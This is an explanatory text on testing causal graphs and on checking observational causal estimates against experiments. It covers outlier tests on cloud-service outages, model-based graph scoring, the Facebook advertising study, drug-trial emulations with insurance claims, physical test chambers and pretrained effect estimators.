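One test adds up the jumps. For a total of T over two services, the p-value is e^(−T) × (1 + T). The reversed call graph has a total of 0 and a p-value of 1. The original call graph has a total of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.8%, so we can reject it as a causal graph after one outage. Another test uses only the largest jump, which is 4.6 for the original call graph, and gives a p-value of 2%.

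If we don't know the root cause but are sure that there is only one, we can leave out each service in turn and use the largest p-value. For the call graph, we get the largest p-value, 5.6%, by leaving out the website, which reduces the total to 4.6. The same outage would then not quite be enough to reject the graph. In Orchard and colleagues' simulations with 20 variables, not knowing the root cause made only a small difference.

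The tests should measure how surprising each service's delay is given the delays of its direct causes, but the jumps only approximate this. Orchard and colleagues prove that the approximation usually works, but it requires the true graph to be a polytree, meaning it has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Another version of the tests estimates the conditional probabilities directly and works for any causal graph without cycles, but these estimates can be poor when a service has many causes. Both versions assume that the measurements are continuous and the graph includes all common causes. They also require that nobody chose the outage for testing because its measurements looked extreme, since that would bias the scores. Engineers usually discover outages from extreme measurements, so they may have to cause some faults on purpose.

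The tests are good at detecting two kinds of error. In one, a service that the fault reached has no causes in the graph, or only causes that the fault didn't reach. In the other, the graph treats a service's effects as its causes. The tests can detect this second error only if the outlier weakens as it spreads. If two variables are normally distributed with a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.9, an outlier's score typically falls by at least 19% (1 − 0.9²) from cause to effect. If the graph reverses the arrow, an outlier with a score of 9.2 would then produce a jump of at least 1.7, which may not be enough on its own to reject the graph. A stronger outlier gives the tests more power. The test based on the largest jump works best if the graph has one serious error, and the test that adds up the jumps works better if it has many moderate ones.

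Orchard and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset of faults in a cloud system for a pet shop. The reversed call graph did better than chance in the permutation test at every level of traffic. But the outlier tests rejected it more often than the 5% expected for a correct graph, and for almost every fault when traffic was high. So the graph seems to contain information about the system without being the true causal graph.

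Part of the reason may be that the system is not a polytree. Eulig and colleagues' graph of a similar website has 40 arrows among 39 services, and a polytree of 39 variables has at most 38. However, the version of the test that does not assume a polytree rejected the pet shop graph even more often. Unlike the polytree version, it rejected the accepted graph of a laboratory light tunnel a little more than 5% of the time, so it may reject slightly too many graphs.

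For comparison, Orchard and colleagues also tried rejecting every graph that was not Markov equivalent to the one found by a discovery algorithm. In the simulations, this test rejected almost every graph, including the true one. Because discovered graphs are so unstable, disagreement with one is weak evidence against an engineer's graph.

### Scoring graphs with a pretrained model

*CausalGrade* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) instead gives each graph a score that is meant to be higher when the graph has fewer errors. The method uses statistics from the data, including correlations, tests of conditional independence and comparisons of how well each variable in a pair predicts the other. It combines these with probabilities from *CDFM* (2026), a causal discovery model trained on simulated datasets with known graphs.

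Both go to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each ordered pair of variables, Zhong and colleagues ask it whether the first directly causes the second. The variables are labelled only by number, so Jev can't rely on what it knows about databases or proteins. If Q is the probability that Jev gives for an arrow, the graph's score is

sum of Q over the arrows it contains + sum of (1 − Q) over the arrows it leaves out.

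Suppose Jev gives a probability of 0.8 for the arrow from database to search, 0.7 for the arrow from search to website, and 0.1 for each of the other four possible arrows. The chain then scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.1 out of 6. If the probabilities are right, we should expect the chain to have 0.9 errors, counting a reversed arrow as two.

Zhong and colleagues scored the graphs that four discovery algorithms produced from 300 simulated datasets. Graphs with higher scores tended to have fewer errors, with rank correlations from −0.52 to −0.76 depending on the algorithm. In another test, they used the method to choose the best of five candidate graphs for each dataset. The table shows how often three methods chose the best graph.

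| Data | CausalGrade | Self-compatibility | CDFM's probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated datasets | 54.4% | 48.4% | 19.6% |
| 400 samples from a light tunnel | 96.75% | 78.0% | 0% |
| 200 samples of the protein data | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.0% |

CausalGrade did best in every row, although the samples in each of the last two rows come from a single dataset and overlap heavily. Choosing at random would succeed at least 20% of the time, so CDFM's probabilities were no help on their own. They added little to the full method, which still succeeded on 53.8% of the simulated datasets without them, but on only 18.8% without the statistical report.

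These results may reflect skill at choosing the right number of arrows more than skill at choosing the right arrows. The five candidates for each dataset came from the same CDFM probabilities, with cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, so they differ mainly in how many arrows they contain. CausalGrade favours graphs with few arrows, because any arrow with a probability below 0.5 lowers the score. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated these two skills. A comparison with a rule that always used the same cut-off would have helped.

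The score also depends on Jev's probabilities being accurate. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) covers 37 datasets for tasks such as classification and content moderation, which are very different from judging causal arrows. CausalGrade has no threshold for rejecting a graph, so it can rank the engineers' candidates but can't show that the best one is good enough.

### Errors that the tests miss

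A graph can be seriously wrong without implying anything that the data contradict. The graphs of the two doctors who disagreed about acidosis and lung damage connect all three pairs of variables, so neither graph implies any independence, and E is 100% for both. Independence tests can't help choose between them, even though the estimated effect of acidosis is nearly twice as large under one graph as under the other.

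Independence tests also fail to detect unnecessary arrows, because adding an arrow only removes independence claims that the data could contradict. The outlier tests don't detect unnecessary arrows either, if the arrows don't run from an effect to its cause. DoWhy can suggest arrows to remove, and it correctly identified the false one in its demonstration, but this kind of check may also remove a true arrow whose effect is weak. Leaving a doubtful arrow in is usually safer, as long as it doesn't point the wrong way.

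A hidden common cause behind an existing arrow is more dangerous. Suppose the search and payment services run on the same machine and slow down together when it is busy, but neither affects the other. An engineer who doesn't know they share a machine draws an arrow from search to payment. The two delays are correlated, as the arrow implies, so every independence test can pass. A discovery algorithm might draw the same arrow for every set of variables that includes both services, and CausalGrade would treat the correlation as evidence for the arrow. The company could then spend money on a faster search service to speed up payments, but payments would stay just as slow.

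An outage might expose the mistake, but only if it began in the right place. If only the search service failed and payments ran normally, the outlier test that uses conditional probabilities could detect that payments were surprisingly fast. The simpler version would miss this because it checks only whether scores rise from cause to effect. If the shared machine failed instead, both services would slow down and the false arrow would look right.

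## Advertising campaigns: causal estimates compared with experiments

The engineer who drew a false arrow from search to payment could discover the mistake by slowing the search service at random times and checking whether payments slow down too. People who estimate effects from past records usually do so because they can't run such an experiment, so they rarely find out how accurate their estimates were. But a few organisations run enough experiments that researchers can estimate the same effects from ordinary records, without using the experimental results, and then compare their estimates with those results.

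Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Most of their estimates were much too high.

### An experiment without its control group

The experiments ran in the United States and began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median one lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million people. Facebook randomly assigned people in each advertiser's target audience to a test group, which could see the ad, or a control group, which could not. When the ad won an auction for space on a control group member's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. The advertisers tracked 1,673 outcomes, from early steps such as viewing a page to late ones such as buying something.

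Not everyone in a test group sees the ad. The median share was 77%, which the invented numbers below also use.

| | People | Of whom buy |
|---|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad | 77,000 | 1,848 |
| Test group, did not see it | 23,000 | 230 |
| Control group | 100,000 | 2,001 |

The test group makes 2,078 purchases, 77 more than the control group. Only people who saw the ad can have responded to it, so all 77 extra purchases came from them. Of the people who saw the ad, 1,848 bought something, and 1,771 would have done so without it. The ad's "lift" is the increase as a share of those who would have bought anyway, which is 77/1,771, or 4.3%.

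An advertiser who runs an ordinary campaign has no control group and sees only the first two rows. Of the people who saw the ad, 2.4% bought something, compared with 1.0% of those who didn't, an apparent lift of 140%. The ad didn't cause most of this gap. People have to use Facebook during the campaign to see the ad, and those who spend more time online also tend to buy more online. The auctions also favour ads that Facebook expects a person to act on.

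Gordon and colleagues discarded the control groups and tried to recover the lift by adjusting for more than 5,000 features, a level of detail few advertisers could get. The features included age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to respond to the ad.

They tried two methods, propensity score matching and double machine learning (DML). Propensity score matching predicts each person's chance of seeing the ad, sorts people into 100 groups with similar chances, and compares those who did and didn't see it within each group. DML had worked for ad spend in the simulated subscription business. The table shows the median lift by each method, and the median gap between DML's estimate and the experiment's for the same outcome.

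| Outcome | Experiment | DML | Matching | Typical error of DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

DML's estimate differed from the experiment's by a statistically significant amount for 75% of the outcomes, and the matching estimate did for 89%. These errors were not small, though with millions of people in each experiment, even a small error can be statistically significant. Suppose an advertiser needs purchases to rise by 10% to cover the cost of a campaign. If the estimated lift was 24% and the true lift was 5%, they would run the campaign and lose money. If they needed a rise of only 3%, they would still be right to run it.

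Both adjustment methods came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did for roughly four in five outcomes. But DML removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error for only about 20% of early outcomes, 42% of middle ones and 31% of late ones.

### The cause that nobody recorded

Both methods assume that the recorded features account for every common cause of seeing the ad and buying the product. The corresponding graph has arrows from the features to both seeing the ad and buying, an arrow from seeing the ad to buying, and no other variable that affects both. Drawing the graph makes it easier to ask what might be missing.

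For example, a woman's sofa breaks in the second week of a campaign, and she starts looking at sofas online. Facebook's predictions change in response and she sees more sofa ads, but she was going to buy a sofa anyway. The researchers' data on her interests and activity date from the Sunday before the campaign. Their copy of Facebook's estimate of her response dates from the first auction that considered her, and Facebook has updated the estimate many times since. Her broken sofa is a confounder even if the graph omits it. The tests that the engineers used on their cloud system could not have revealed it, because the graph connects features, ad and purchase to one another and so implies no independence to test.

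Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Modeling who sees an ad requires knowing what went into each auction, and Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day without keeping those details for measuring ads later. They cite one encouraging case, in which the researcher Tunuguntla, who had the auction data from building a bidding system, came close to an experiment's result with a different method.

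Their explanation is convincing for the general overestimation, but the model may also have caused errors. In one group of middle outcomes, the experiments found a median lift of 56%, while a quarter of DML's estimates were −100% or lower. A lift of −100% would mean that the ad stopped everybody from taking the step, and anything lower is impossible. DML gives each person who didn't see the ad a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is their predicted chance of seeing it. Someone with a 50% chance counts once and someone with a 99% chance counts 99 times, so a few people with a high p can greatly change the estimate. This would also fit the finding that errors tended to be larger in campaigns that reached more of their audience, which leave fewer people for comparison.

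Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but they were still large. Moakler worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and the other two researchers were part-time employees there so that they could use the data. Still, a company that sells advertising has little to gain from a finding that common methods exaggerate the effects of ads.

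### Drug trials and insurance records

The comparison is more favourable in medicine. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team looked for patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the two treatments. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and compared how often the trial's main outcome occurred. They registered each plan before looking at the results.

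The correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. Two of the 32 trials have no pooled result because the database results conflicted. The table shows five of the remaining 30. A hazard ratio is the rate of the outcome with the drug divided by the rate with the alternative, so a value below 1 favours the drug.

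| Trial | Randomised trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| EINSTEIN PE (blood clots) | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In LEADER, adjustment removed almost all of the bias, and in HORIZON-PFT it removed most of it. SAVOR-TIMI has a missing common cause, as in the broken sofa example. The trial compared a new diabetes drug with a placebo and found no effect on the heart. Doctors don't prescribe placebos, so the team used patients on a much cheaper type of drug as the comparison group. Insurance claims contain little information about wealth, and richer patients may be more likely to get the expensive drug and less likely to have a heart attack. The team used the same kind of substitute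 for two other trials, and in both, a drug with no clear effect also looked beneficial in the records.

IMPACT is different because the trial and the records may have measured different effects. Patients had to stop their existing treatment when they entered the trial, which can make lung disease worse for a while. Doctors don't normally stop a treatment like this, so the records can't show what happens when they do. Doctors may also have given the drug to sicker patients, and Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that such explanations are hard to separate.

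A trial can also be wrong, as EINSTEIN PE may have been. It found a hazard ratio of 1.12, while the database estimate was 0.67. EINSTEIN DVT, a sister trial of almost identical design, found 0.68, and the database estimate for it was 0.75. Both trials had wide margins of error, so the database estimate for EINSTEIN PE may be closer to the truth than the trial's result.

### How much the design explains

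The 0.93 correlation needs some caution because the team decided what counted as close imitation after the fact. Removing one or two unusual trials from the full set can also change the overall correlation to anything from 0.44 to 0.86. Two predictions are stronger evidence because the team made them before the trials' results were public. From the records, the team predicted 0.91 for one trial, which reported 0.98, and 1.35 for the other, which reported 1.28. The second result was easy to match, though, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79.

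Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 29 of the pairs. They used a measure of disagreement that equals 1 when there is no more than chance would produce. It started at 1.90 and fell to 1.003 once they allowed for three features of the trials:

- Treatment began in hospital, which insurance claims don't record.
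- Patients had to stop an existing treatment on entering the trial.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking it before then.

This leaves almost nothing for hidden confounders to explain, but Heyard and colleagues chose the three from ten candidates using only 29 pairs. Five of the six trials that made patients stop a treatment were also about asthma or chronic lung disease. If doctors choose lung drugs for reasons that claims data don't record, this would look like an effect of trial design.

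A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives less support to the explanation. It collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations, so design matters. But stopping an existing treatment made no difference on average, and the final model of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in disagreement. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public plan, and the researchers almost always knew the trial's result in advance, so some unsuccessful attempts may never have been published.

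### Why the drug estimates came closer

The drug studies began with less bias than the advertising studies. Across the 29 results reported as ratios in Wang and Schneeweiss's table, the median unadjusted estimate differs from the trial result by a factor of about 1.3, and the median adjusted estimate by a factor of about 1.13. On the same scale, an advertising lift of 5% is a ratio of 1.05. An error of 57 percentage points would raise this to 1.62, which is off by a factor of about 1.5. So the drug estimates were typically closer to the experimental results before any adjustment than the DML estimates were after using 5,000 features.

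This is mainly because of whom the researchers compared. Two patients who have just started different drugs for the same illness have both seen a doctor who decided they needed treatment. But someone who saw an ad and someone who didn't may differ in what matters most, whether they were about to buy. Adjusting for many features can't correct for that difference if the features don't capture it.

The drug project also chose its trials to suit the method. The team required the main confounders to be in the data and to balance after matching, whereas Gordon and colleagues took a random sample of the large experiments on Facebook. A drug trial with a few thousand patients also has a much wider margin of error than an experiment on seven million people, so an estimate can be further from the trial's result and still count as agreeing.

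### Machines with a known graph

A randomised experiment usually measures one effect. To test a method that produces a whole graph, researchers need a system whose causal graph they already know. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two such systems, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, which they describe in *The Causal Chambers*. In the light tunnel, a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a row of sensors. A computer can set 32 of the tunnel's 41 variables, so it can run interventions all day without supervision.

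The builders used physics to draw the graphs and confirmed the arrows with randomised experiments, but they don't claim that a missing arrow proves there is no effect, since some effects may be too weak to detect. The wind tunnel also has a hidden common cause, because the weather outside changes the readings of all its barometers.

Gamella and colleagues ran a different discovery algorithm on each of three kinds of data. Two algorithms used data from the light tunnel, one with ordinary observations and the other with interventions. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colours on the sensors, but did poorly on the filters, whose effect is nonlinear, and on some small extra lights. The third used measurements over time from the wind tunnel and did about as well as guessing, even though it was designed for that type of data.

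The researchers also fitted linear models to predict the first sensor's reading. Models with more variables predicted better as long as the tunnel ran as it had during training. When the researchers changed the tunnel's settings, the model that used only the sensor's direct causes, the three colours, was the most stable. Models with additional variables got worse whenever an intervention affected those variables. What-if edits have the same problem, because a variable that predicts well may stop doing so when someone changes it.

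Another test shows that good results on simulated data may not carry over to real measurements. The researchers used a program to find the formula that links the angles of the filters to the light that gets through. On simulated data with added noise, it found the right formula every time. On measurements from the tunnel, it gave different formulas depending on its random starting point, and all of them fitted about equally well.

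A follow-up, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), tested methods that try to infer underlying causes from raw measurements such as images. Most failed even on a simple simulated version of the system, and some relied on assumptions that don't hold in the real system.

### Estimators that come without a graph

Some recent programs estimate effects without needing a graph from the user. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes one trained on millions of simulated structural causal models. For each model, the program receives observational data and learns to predict the result of an intervention, since the true result can be computed from the simulation. It can then predict the result of an intervention from a real dataset without further training.

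The causal assumptions come from the simulated training data. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) explains that a similar program, CausalPFN, trains only on data without hidden confounding. A user who applies it to a real dataset therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that there is no hidden confounding there either, as Gordon and colleagues did. Do-PFN trains on many different kinds of causal model, so its users make a less definite assumption, roughly that their system resembles the simulated ones.

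When several graphs fit the data equally well, such a program can at best average their answers. In the whispering game, telling Ann "yes" gives Cal an 82% chance of believing "yes" under one of the three equivalent graphs and 50% under the other two. A program trained on the three equally often should answer about 61%, which is wrong under every graph. More records wouldn't help, but a user who knew that Ann spoke first could give the right answer.

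*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares three of these programs on simulated data. The table gives their errors in two settings. In the back-door setting, the recorded variables are enough for adjustment. In the front-door setting, there is a hidden confounder, but a recorded mediator provides another way to work out the effect. The last row gives the error of the best method the researchers set up for each setting.

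| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Method set up for the setting | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubles in the front-door setting, where its training assumption is false. Do-PFN performs about equally well in both settings, but it is the worst of the four methods in the back-door setting. In each setting, the method with the lowest error was chosen by someone who knew which setting they were in. A causal graph would provide that knowledge.

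Do-PFN's developers tested it on simulated data and on two real datasets with widely accepted graphs. The tests on real data are weaker than an experiment because the graphs could be wrong. CDFM, the discovery model that also learned from simulations, gives another reason for caution. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, selecting a graph by CDFM's probabilities never produced the best one for the light tunnel.

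### From one subject to another

RCT-DUPLICATE was meant to find out when to trust records where no trial exists. Slides from Duke University (2022) quote the project's reasoning that if careful studies of insurance data consistently match trials, we can be more confident in such studies when there is no trial for comparison. This makes sense for another comparison of two similar drugs in the same databases. It is much less persuasive for a drug whose only alternative is no treatment, as SAVOR-TIMI shows, and it offers no support for estimates about advertising. Likewise, the failure on Facebook is no reason to reject the diabetes results. In each case, the reliability of the estimate depends on how people came to get the treatment and whether the records capture the reasons.

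A researcher without a trial can at least test the same data on a question with a known answer. Wang and Schneeweiss did this with 35 "control outcomes". For example, a drug for heart failure should not affect the risk of major bleeding, so a difference between the groups would suggest confounding. The results were as expected for 83% of these outcomes. But four of the five drug comparisons that were furthest from their trials had passed this check. A control outcome reveals a difference between the groups only if that difference also affects the outcome, and it can't show that researchers used the trial and the records to answer different questions.

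Gamella and colleagues recommend their tunnels as a sanity check for methods meant to work in many situations. A method that fails on a lamp and two filters may well fail on an economy. Success in the tunnels shows only that a method works on a small system whose important causes are nearly all recorded.

Gordon and colleagues suggest running experiments on some campaigns to learn how the true lift relates to something easy to measure, such as the number of purchases that follow a click on the ad. A company could then predict the lift of campaigns it hadn't tested. It would no longer need to record every reason why someone saw an ad, but it would have to assume that the new campaigns resemble the tested ones. If it had tested only campaigns aimed at new customers, the prediction could be badly wrong for a campaign aimed at people who already have the product in their basket.
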